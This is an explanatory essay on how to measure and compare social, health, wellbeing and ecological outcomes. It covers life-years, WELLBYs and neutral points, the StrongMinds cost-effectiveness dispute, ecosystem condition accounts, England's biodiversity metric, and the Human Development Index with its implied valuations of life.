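Canning shows that only one ranking of social outcomes satisfies a certain pair of axioms. Roughly, the first axiom lets an analyst replace each person's actual life with the number of standard years that the person considers just as good, and the second lets the analyst add up these years across people. Canning also shows that analysts who follow this ranking must measure willingness to pay in life-years rather than money.

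Suppose a rich woman values one more standard year at $100,000, and a poor man values it at $2,000. A project gives her $50,000 and costs him $5,000, for a net gain of $45,000. But if those rates hold for the sums involved, she gains half a standard year and he loses two and a half, so the project does more harm than good.

The philosopher John Broome arrives at a similar unit, the healthy year. To compare people, an analyst needs a good that benefits everyone equally. Broome rules out a whole life, because saving a child adds more years than saving an old man, and a year of life, because a year in good health is better than one in pain. He accepts that the healthy year is only an approximation, since it is probably better for someone rich. But happiness rises much more slowly than income, so assuming that a healthy year is worth the same to everyone is far more accurate than assuming that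 a dollar is.

Broome criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of climate damage, which counted one Swiss death about the same as 20 Bangladeshi deaths because Swiss incomes are higher. Giving every life the same price would not be enough to fix this. Suppose a Bangladeshi would pay $5,000 for a healthy year and a government values that year at $100,000. The government might then spend $80,000 on safety to gain that year for someone who would much rather have had $10,000 in cash. Broome proposes multiplying all of a person's willingness to pay, for food and schools as well as safety, by whatever weight makes a healthy year count equally for everyone.

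### Putting income and health in one formula

Cookson and colleagues offer a version that a government could calculate from data it already has. Their "wellbeing QALY" adjusts each year for income as well as health. A score of 1 is a year in full health on the income of an average person in a rich country, which they set at $30,000. In the simplest version:

Wellbeing in a year = health weight + income score − 1

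The income score is 1 at $30,000 and 0 at $300, the level at which they assume that life in full health is only just worth living. Between and beyond these points, it follows a curve on which each extra dollar adds less than the one before:

Income score = (300^−0.26 − income^−0.26) ÷ (300^−0.26 − 30,000^−0.26)

The score is 0.39 at $1,000 a year and 0.56 at $2,000. An extra $1,000 therefore adds 0.17 wellbeing QALYs to the year of someone who has $1,000, but only about 0.004 for someone who already has $30,000.

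The formula can also give a person a negative score, which would make saving their life count as a harm. Someone with $1,000 a year and a health weight of 0.5 scores 0.5 + 0.39 − 1 = −0.11. Cookson and colleagues suggest also testing versions in which illness reduces the benefit of extra income, and in one of these the same person scores +0.04. They also try a minimum income of $10,000, near what the poorest citizens of a rich country live on. With that minimum, the simple formula would give negative scores to most healthy people in the DRC. An evaluator of bed nets could hardly accept that, so the choice of minimum income matters far more for charities working in poor countries than for a British tax on alcohol, the kind of policy the formula suits best.

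Franklin, in *Respecting Equality in Economic Option Appraisal*, objects to any scale that makes an extra year worth less to people whose lives are harder. Franklin would value everyone's future years equally when a decision is made, and measure other benefits by how much of their remaining life people would give up to get them. If one person's life scores 0.4 and another's 0.8, raising each score by a tenth adds 0.04 and 0.08 on a common scale, but Franklin would count the two gains equally. This avoids treating poor people's survival as less important. However, the method no longer compares how well two people's lives are going, and that comparison is one reason for helping the poorer person first.

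### A new unit does not make the sum fair

Fleurbaey and Hammitt argue that adding up life-years without weights has much the same fault as adding up dollars. The total is the same whether an extra year goes to someone who would have died at 30 or to someone who would have died at 90. People also tend to give up more of something when they have plenty of it. Suppose residents of a healthy district would each give up 0.2 years of life for a park, while residents of a district where people die young would each give up only 0.1. The sum then favours the healthy district, just as a sum in dollars favours a rich one.

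Broome replies that short lives are unfair, but that the unfairness comes from people's situation, not from the valuation. He argues that governments should correct it by redistributing to poorer countries, in addition to any action the sum supports. This position is coherent, but a donor who relies only on the sum will miss the extra reason to help people who die young.

The choice of unit often makes little difference, because income weights can make a healthy year count equally for rich and poor even when the unit is money. Fleurbaey and Hammitt therefore prefer money with suitable weights, which can also reflect how much priority a society wants to give the worst off.

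### Counting satisfaction directly

The most ambitious proposal is to ask people how their lives are going. A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. Raising someone from 3 to 5 for six months produces one WELLBY, and so does raising them from 3 to 4 for a year. For a programme that doesn't affect survival:

WELLBYs = sum over people and years of (satisfaction with the programme − satisfaction without it)

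A befriending service that raises the life satisfaction of 500 lonely people by 0.4 points for a year produces 200 WELLBYs, even if none of them becomes healthier. The UK Treasury has had guidance on using such measures to appraise policies since 2021. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that evaluates charities in WELLBYs, says it was invited to advise on an update in late 2025.

The Unjournal, which organises public peer reviews of research, held a workshop in March 2026 on how reliably WELLBYs can compare programmes, especially in poor countries. Its briefing *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), drafted with the help of AI, sets out the assumptions behind such comparisons. The most contested is that each step on the scale is worth the same. Suppose one programme raises a person's score from 7 to 8 for a year and another raises a person's score from 2 to 4 for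 a year. The second produces twice as many WELLBYs. But if true wellbeing rose with the square of the score, the first would add 15 units (64 − 49) and the second only 12 (16 − 4).

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang used this kind of argument to show that many comparisons of average happiness could be reversed. Defenders of these comparisons answer that the reversals often need implausible assumptions about how people use the scale. They also point out that a person's single answer is a better predictor than income, employment and education combined of whether that person will move house, leave a partner or quit a job. This is good evidence that the answers contain information, though it can't show that a step from 2 to 3 is worth exactly as much as a step from 7 to 8.

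Comparisons also require a one-point change to represent about the same change in wellbeing for different people. If Ann always answers two points higher than Bob would in her place, the change in her score is still correct. But if one of Ann's points represents half a unit of wellbeing and one of Bob's represents one and a half, a two-point rise is one unit for her and three for him. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly between the two arms of a trial, but not between separate trials, such as one of therapy in Uganda and one of cash in Kenya, which often ask different questions too. Therapy can also change how people use the scale, for instance by teaching them to judge their lives less harshly.

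Fleurbaey and Hammitt add that a sum of satisfaction scores can go against people's own judgement. In their example, Ann and Bob have the same preferences and swap situations. Their scores change from 6 and 9 to 7 and 7, so the total falls from 15 to 14, although the only real change is which of them has the better life.

### Where the scale reaches zero

Valuing a programme that saves lives also requires a neutral level, the level of life satisfaction at which living another year is neither good nor bad for the person. A year at 5 out of 10 is worth 5 WELLBYs if the neutral level is 0, 3 if it is 2, and nothing if it is 5. Saving someone who then lives 40 such years is therefore worth 200, 120 or 0 WELLBYs. The neutral level cancels out when a programme only improves the lives of people who would have been alive anyway.

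The Unjournal's briefing lists estimates of the neutral point from 0.56 to 6.05. IDinsight got the lowest by asking 70 people in Ghana and Kenya at what point life becomes worse than dying. The highest comes from asking people what level would be minimally acceptable for living an extra year. In British pilot surveys, a question about when life stops being worth living gave 1.26, while one about the balance between satisfaction and dissatisfaction gave 5.30. The largest survey, of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK, gave about 2.4 or 2.5, and the Treasury uses 1. People seem to be answering different questions, so a larger sample alone won't resolve the disagreement. Evaluators first have to decide which question matches what they mean by neutral.

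### The dispute over StrongMinds

StrongMinds, a charity working mainly in Uganda and Zambia, treats depression through group therapy led by people with a few weeks' training. In 2023 the Happier Lives Institute estimated that StrongMinds produced 77 WELLBYs per $1,000. GiveWell reviewed the estimate that March and instead estimated 17, with a plausible range of 3 to 57.

| Step | Happier Lives Institute | GiveWell |
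|---|---|---|
| Initial effect, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extra discounts for bias and delivery at scale | none | × 0.51 |
| How long the effect lasts | × 2.1 | × 1.7 |
| Benefits to the rest of the household | × 3.6 | × 1.6 |
| Satisfaction points per standard deviation | × 2.17 | × 1.56 |
| WELLBYs per person treated | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Cost per person treated | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |

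The two sides agreed about the initial effect. Their biggest disagreement, which accounts for a factor of 2.2, was about how much the rest of the household benefits. The institute assumed that each other household member gained 53% as much as the person in therapy, while GiveWell guessed 15%. The institute relied on three small studies of families with a sick or injured child, in which a parent's recovery might matter unusually much to the child. A blogger noticed that in one of these studies the parents' depression had got worse.

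GiveWell's extra discounts, which it described as subjective guesses, account for another factor of 2.0. They allow for clients saying what they think the charity wants to hear, journals favouring positive results, and programmes working less well outside trials. GiveWell also found the institute's conclusion hard to believe, because it implied that treating about 20 people was worth more than averting a child's death. This argument is weaker, since researchers ask people about their own lives to avoid relying on outsiders' intuitions.

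The Happier Lives Institute has since revised much of this. It now draws on 84 trials and puts the benefit to each household member at 16%, almost the same as GiveWell's guess. As of July 2025, it estimates that StrongMinds produces 1.80 WELLBYs per person treated at a cost of $45, or 40 per $1,000. The institute's *Happier Lives Fund* (2026) still used about that rate in May 2026, counting $42,748 sent to StrongMinds as 1,726 WELLBYs. For comparison, *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (2024), also from the institute, estimates 7.55 per $1,000 for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people.

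The institute's current effect per person is the same as GiveWell's from 2023, and nearly all of the difference between 17 and 40 comes from the lower cost. StrongMinds now delivers 78% of its therapy through partners, mostly government health workers and teachers. The $45 is based on StrongMinds' own spending, so it may leave out the value of what those workers would otherwise have done. Partners could also do less good per client than StrongMinds' own staff.

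The most direct evidence is a randomised trial of a version of the programme among adolescents in Uganda, which found only a small effect. The institute gives this trial a weight of 20%, because young people led the groups, the partner was new to the work and 44% of participants never attended a session. These are fair reasons for caution, but the estimate depends on the weight chosen. If the trial alone implied 0.4 WELLBYs per person and the other evidence 2.15, a 20% weight would give the institute's estimate of 1.80, and a 50% weight would give about 1.28, or 28 WELLBYs per $1,000.

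The charity's own figures are much more flattering. StrongMinds' *2026 Q1 Report* (2026) shows clients rating their lives at 3.1 out of 10 before therapy and 7.5 a year after it. Taken at face value, that rise is worth more than 4 WELLBYs a year to the client alone. But there was no comparison group, people who start therapy at a low point often recover anyway, and 7.5 is more than twice the Ugandan average of 3.5. Some clients probably gave higher ratings out of politeness. According to StrongMinds' *Sandbox Evidence Page*, in July 2026 the charity posted a preprint of a pilot trial that examines this bias. Atuhumuza (2026) has registered a further randomised trial, *Evaluating the Effects of StrongMinds Community-Based Group Interpersonal Therapy on Depression*, which will test the six-week course as StrongMinds normally runs it.

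Two reviewers for the Unjournal rated the Happier Lives Institute's 2024 report highly but worried about how many judgement calls it contained. One calculated that the institute's estimates for charities were about 25 WELLBYs per $1,000 higher than those of other evaluators. The institute replied that it searches for the best charities in poor countries, while the others mostly assess British ones, and that the difference is no longer statistically significant once the calculation allows for this. That seems reasonable, but settling the question would require several evaluators to assess the same charities.

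Even if everyone accepted 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, StrongMinds' rank against the Against Malaria Foundation would still depend on the neutral level. In 2023 the institute assumed that averting a death from malaria cost $3,000 and added 50 years at an average satisfaction of 4.95. Including 6.4 WELLBYs for grief avoided and higher incomes:

WELLBYs per $1,000 = (4.95 − neutral level) × 50 ÷ 3 + 6.4

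The result is 81 with a neutral level of 0.5, 56 with a level of 2 and 6 with a level of 5. Bed nets score higher than StrongMinds if the neutral level is below about 2.9. If averting a death costs $4,100 instead, as GiveWell expects in the DRC, that threshold falls to about 2.1. A donor using the largest survey's neutral level of about 2.4 would therefore choose the nets at the lower cost but StrongMinds' therapy at $4,100.

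## Scoring ecosystems and societies against a healthy reference

A QALY places a person's health on a scale from death, at 0, to full health, at 1. Ecologists and statisticians have built similar scales for forests, rivers and whole countries. They describe a healthy state, make it the top of the scale, choose a worst state as the bottom, and score what they observe by how much of the distance it covers:

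Score = (observed − worst) ÷ (reference − worst)

If a healthy river has 20 species of fish and a dead one has none, a river with 12 scores 0.6. The formula also works when a lower measurement is better. If the worst level of a pollutant is 50 milligrams per litre and the healthy level is zero, a river with 10 milligrams per litre scores (10 − 50) ÷ (0 − 50) = 0.8.

An organisation's counterfactual impact is the score with it minus the score without it. If a healthy river has 20 species, a charity that keeps 12 in a river that would otherwise have 8 has an impact of 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2. Multiplying this by the river's length and the number of years gives a quantity that evaluators can add up, much like QALYs.

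### Condition accounts for ecosystems

The United Nations' *System of Environmental-Economic Accounting*, or SEEA, is an international handbook for official statistics on nature. Statisticians who follow its part on ecosystems first record measurements, such as soil acidity, tree cover or the number of bird species, at the start and end of a period. They then turn each measurement into a score with the formula above, and may combine the scores into one index. Six to ten well-chosen measurements should be enough for one type of ecosystem.

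The handbook's worked example combines eight scores into an index that falls from 0.611 to 0.360. One score, for the surrounding landscape, has half of the total weight and accounts for 0.15 of the fall. With equal weights, the index would fall from 0.714 to 0.494, so the same measurements would make the ecosystem look healthier at both dates.

Averaging can also hide a loss. The handbook mentions a forest that loses birds while dead wood, another sign of a healthy forest, builds up. If both scores start at 0.6, and the bird score falls to 0.2 while the dead-wood score rises to 1, their average is still 0.6.

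| Way of combining the two scores | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Geometric mean | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Lowest score | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The geometric mean, here the square root of the product of the two scores, gives low scores more influence. Using the lowest score doesn't let high scores compensate for low ones at all, but a charity that improved everything except the birds would then get no credit.

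The reference condition is the healthy state at the top of the scale. SEEA recommends using the natural state, meaning an ecosystem without major human modification. This is hard to define where people have burned, grazed or farmed the land for thousands of years, and it makes little sense for a wheat field, so farmland and cities can have references of their own. A farm that scores 0.9 and a forest that scores 0.7 may therefore be measured against different references. If a company cleared the forest to make the farm, an average that ignored this difference would show an improvement. SEEA advises against averaging across ecosystems with different references, and the lost forest would appear in a separate account of the area each ecosystem covers. *A review of ecosystem condition accounts* found that only about half of the studies it covered used a reference at all.

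These accounts compare the start of a period with its end, whereas an organisation's impact is the difference between the world with it and the world without it. Suppose a charity protects 100 hectares of wetland whose score falls from 0.6 to 0.5 over ten years, but would have fallen to 0.3 without the charity. The account shows a loss equivalent to 10 hectares of healthy wetland, although the charity's impact by the tenth year is a gain equivalent to 20 hectares.

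### England's biodiversity metric

England uses a similar calculation when developers build on land. Under the government's guidance, *Calculate biodiversity value with the statutory biodiversity metric*, a developer counts the "biodiversity units" on a site beforehand and has to end up with 10% more:

Units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Distinctiveness is a score for the type of habitat, condition is a score for its state, and strategic significance depends on whether a local plan identifies the place as important for nature. For two hectares of grassland:

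2 hectares × 4 × 2 × 1 = 16 units

If building destroys all of it, the developer needs 17.6 units. New habitat counts for less than existing habitat, because it may fail and takes years to mature. Suppose the developer can create similar grassland with a condition score of 3, and the deductions for risk and delay leave 60% of its value. Each hectare is then worth 4 × 3 × 1 × 0.6 = 7.2 units, so the developer needs to create about 2.4 hectares.

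The formula alone would permit some bad trades. One hectare of a habitat with a distinctiveness of 8, in the same condition, is also worth 16 units, so two hectares of the grassland could replace it. To prevent this, the rules in *The statutory biodiversity metric* (2024), from the British environment ministry, Defra, require developers to replace habitat with the same kind or a better one, and highly distinctive habitat with exactly the same type. Maldon District Council's *How to complete a Biodiversity Metric* adds that developers cannot convert units between areas of habitat, linear habitats such as hedgerows, and watercourses. These rules mostly limit the formula to trades between similar habitats, which seems wise.

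The metric also uses habitat as a stand-in for wildlife and doesn't measure biodiversity directly, a limit that the Scottish Government's *Measuring biodiversity* noted in an earlier version. If a pesticide killed most of a meadow's insects but left its plants unharmed, the number of units might not change. And the formula doesn't deduct habitat that a landowner would have restored anyway, the same weakness that led to over-crediting in forest carbon projects.

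### Pricing what nature provides

Gross ecosystem product (GEP) is a measure in money of what an area's ecosystems do for people in a year:

GEP = Σ (quantity of each service × its price)

The services include timber, clean water, flood protection and places for tourists to visit. If a service has no market price, analysts estimate one, for instance from how much people are willing to pay for it.

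A funder might be able to save only one of two wetlands of the same size. One is a damaged marsh above a city, with a condition score of 0.4, that prevents $2 million of flood damage a year. The other is an untouched bog far from any town that scores 0.95 and provides services worth $50,000. The funder would save the marsh if ranking by GEP, but the bog if ranking by condition.

GEP leaves out species that nobody uses or would pay to keep, and it can rise because nature has become scarcer. If half of a region's wetlands disappear and the price of clean water triples as a result, the water from the remaining half is worth 50% more than the original total. Condition scores avoid these problems, but they don't show whether anybody benefits. According to SEEA, healthier ecosystems can supply more of many services, but the relationship varies by service and often isn't linear. A funder who cares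 about both people and wildlife needs both GEP and condition scores.

### An index of a healthy society

The best-known score for a whole society is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines health, education and income, each scored between fixed limits. The table applies those limits to Costa Rica's figures from UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025).

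| Measure | Costa Rica | Worst | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 80.8 years | 20 | 85 | 0.935 |
| Schooling a child can expect | 16.3 years | 0 | 18 | 0.906 |
| Average schooling of adults | 8.8 years | 0 | 15 | 0.587 |
| Income per person | $23,417 | $100 | $75,000 | 0.824 |

The income score uses logarithms, so each doubling of income adds the same amount to the score. The two schooling scores average 0.746. The HDI is the geometric mean of the health, education and income scores. Here that is the cube root of 0.935 × 0.746 × 0.824, or about 0.83, which is close to UNDP's published figure of 0.833.

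An index like this could serve as a common unit for organisations:

Impact = people affected × years × (index with the organisation − index without it)

One unit would equal moving one person from the bottom of the scale to the top for a year. A clinic, a school and a jobs programme could then report in the same unit.

National figures are too coarse to measure the change, however. Suppose an organisation adds 0.1 years to Costa Rica's life expectancy. The health score rises by 0.1 ÷ 65, or about 0.0015, and the HDI by about 0.0005. UNDP publishes the HDI to three decimal places, so the change might not be visible. Yet across five million people, the gain is 500,000 years of life. Errors in the data also affect the index more than most organisations could. Ghislandi, Sanderson and Scherbov (2018), in *A Simple Measure of Human Development*, cite an estimate that such errors put 34% of countries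 in the wrong HDI group. An evaluator would have to use a comparison group to measure effects on the people an organisation reaches, and take only the relative weights from the index.

The Social Progress Index, produced by the nonprofit Social Progress Imperative, has no income component. The nonprofit's *What GDP Misses About Global Progress* presents a 2026 edition covering 171 countries. If a charity gives cash to poor families, the HDI registers a benefit as soon as their incomes rise, while the Social Progress Index registers one only if the families then become, say, healthier or better educated. Leaving out income avoids counting a benefit twice, first as money and then as the health that the money buys. But if a family spends the cash on a wedding, the charity probably gets no credit.

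Ghislandi and colleagues go further and propose an index based only on how long people live. Their Human Life Indicator is the geometric mean of ages at death, so early deaths pull it down sharply. If everyone in a country dies at 70, the indicator is 70. If a tenth of people die at age one and the rest at 77.7, life expectancy is still 70, but the indicator is about 50.

This indicator has a correlation of 0.93 with the HDI across countries, which suggests that it loses little information when ranking them. It would lose much more when ranking organisations. People in countries with good schools also tend to live longer, but a scholarship fund can educate people without preventing any deaths, and it would then score zero. Leaving income and schooling out of an index is as much a judgement as giving them any other weight, because it sets their weight to zero.

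### The price of a year of life

Any index that combines health and income implies a price for health, even if its designers didn't mean to set one. The economist Martin Ravallion calculated the prices implied by the HDI after UNDP switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010.

With a geometric mean, the index stays the same if the income score falls by the same proportion as the health score rises. An extra year of life raises the health score by a proportion of 1 ÷ (life expectancy − 20). Finding the fall in income that cancels this gives, for small changes:

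Value of a year of life, as a share of income = ln(income ÷ lowest income on the scale) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

In Ghislandi and colleagues' data, Austria has an income of $43,609 and a life expectancy of 81.6 years, so the share is 6.08 ÷ 61.6, or about 10%. Their exact figure for a whole extra year is 9.3% for Austria and 6.2% for Haiti. A year of life therefore has a lower price in Haiti, even as a share of its much lower income.

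The dollar value that the Human Development Index places on an extra year of life expectancy falls towards zero as a country's income approaches the bottom of the index's scale, and Zimbabwe's income was almost at the bottom in 2010. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that the index valued an extra year at $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. If a policy had raised Zimbabweans' incomes by 52 cents a year and shortened their life expectancy by a year, the index would have counted it as progress. The highest value was over 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's.

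UNDP had good reason to switch from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, because in an arithmetic mean high scores on some components can fully make up for a very low one. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an arithmetic mean of 0.7 but a geometric mean of 0.62. But the switch also lowered the implied price of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

Ravallion prefers another family of indices, which allow less substitution without placing such a low value on life in poor countries. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that these indices have more sensible trade-offs, but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. It proposes a way to build an index that does both well.

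Francisco Rodriguez defended the HDI by arguing that trade-offs were not relevant to it and that calculating them was incorrect. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodriguez also criticised the old index for allowing too much substitution, which is a complaint about trade-offs. Even if Rodriguez's defence works for ranking countries, it can't help a funder who needs the index's trade-offs to compare a clinic with a jobs programme.

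Another problem with the geometric mean is that it can give more weight to a health gain in a rich country than to the same gain in a poor one. Suppose a rich country scores 0.9 on each of health, education and income, and a poor one scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Raising the health score by 0.01, about eight months of life expectancy, adds 0.0033 to the rich country's index and 0.0027 to the poor country's. If the cost per person were the same, an agency that maximised this index would lengthen lives in the rich country first.

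Canning's standardised life-year avoids this by giving equal value to every year lived at a standard level of health and income. Fleurbaey and Ponthiere (2022), in *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*, trace the difficulty to a conflict between the intuition that an extra year of life should have the same value everywhere and the intuition that its value depends on how good the year is.

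### Who decides what healthy means

The reference also affects the weights, because each step counts for less when the range is wider. Suppose one project saves 4 of a river's 20 possible fish species, an impact of 0.2, while another saves 6 of a woodland's 40 possible bird species, an impact of 0.15. If ecologists decide that a healthy woodland has only 24 bird species, the woodland project's impact rises to 0.25, more than the river project's.

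For societies, the reference also depends on a view of what a good life includes. Income above $75,000 doesn't raise a country's HDI score, and Ghislandi and colleagues ask why the limit isn't $65,000 or $85,000. A country's score could fall if its people chose shorter careers and more time with their families, even if they were happier.

Adding measures makes an index less narrow. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report by the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes 31 indicators to complement gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of economic output. They include loneliness, discrimination, homicide and greenhouse gas emissions. The group also warns that numbers cannot meaningfully capture torture or forced disappearances, and asks for other kinds of monitoring alongside the indicators.

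Each measure added to an index needs a weight. The panel calls equal weights transparent but essentially arbitrary. Experts or public consultations can set the weights instead, though the results depend on who takes part and how organisers frame the questions. Analysts can also infer weights from people's choices or from surveys of life satisfaction. This ties the index to what people want, but it brings back the problems of measuring willingness to pay and comparing satisfaction scores.

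### Dashboards and the case for a single number

The panel recommends publishing its 31 indicators side by side, as a dashboard. It wants governments to set up national versions by 2027 and the UN to report on every country each year. It also wants a few headline numbers, but its members could not agree on any.

The panel offers two illustrations. The simpler one is household income per person, adjusted up in countries with low inequality and down in those with high inequality. The broader one reduces that figure where health, the environment or another part of life falls short of a benchmark. Researchers have estimated how much weight people give to life expectancy, but not yet how much they give to some of the other parts.

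Governments also disagree about headline numbers. According to the United Nations (2026), some want none, others a few, and others a single index. The talks resumed in November 2026 under Spain and Malaysia, whose roadmap leads towards negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

The choice of headline measure can change which society appears to have improved more. Brosio and Giovannini (2026), in *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe*, report that GDP per person grew by 25% in the United States and 17% in the European Union between 2010 and 2023. On a wellbeing index that one of them helped to build, the EU gained 9.5 points and the United States 1.2. Whether Europe did better depends on what the index includes and how much weight each part gets.

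Supporters of dashboards would rather leave that judgement to the reader. A dashboard shows where a country is doing badly, which an average can hide, and people who disagree about values can still use the same figures. Britain already has one. ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026), from the national statistics office, draws on 59 measures published annually, with seven headline ones published quarterly. For describing a country, a dashboard seems better than an index whose weights few readers will examine.

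But the panel accepts that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another worsens. Funders choosing between organisations have to weigh the indicators anyway, and their weights can be inconsistent if they never write them down.

Suppose $10,000 buys either 100 years of schooling or 20 healthy years of life in one district, and either 100 years of schooling or 50 healthy years in another. A funder who pays for health in the first district and schooling in the second gets 100 years of schooling and 20 healthy years. Swapping the two grants would produce the same schooling and 30 more healthy years. The funder would have avoided this mistake by valuing a healthy year at the same number of years of schooling in both districts, whatever that number was.

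The funder needs only a rough weight. If a healthy year is worth more than five years of schooling, both grants should go to health, and if it is worth less than two, both should go to schooling. In between, the first district should get schooling and the second should get health. An evaluator can publish the separate outcomes with these thresholds, and a funder then only has to decide which range seems right.
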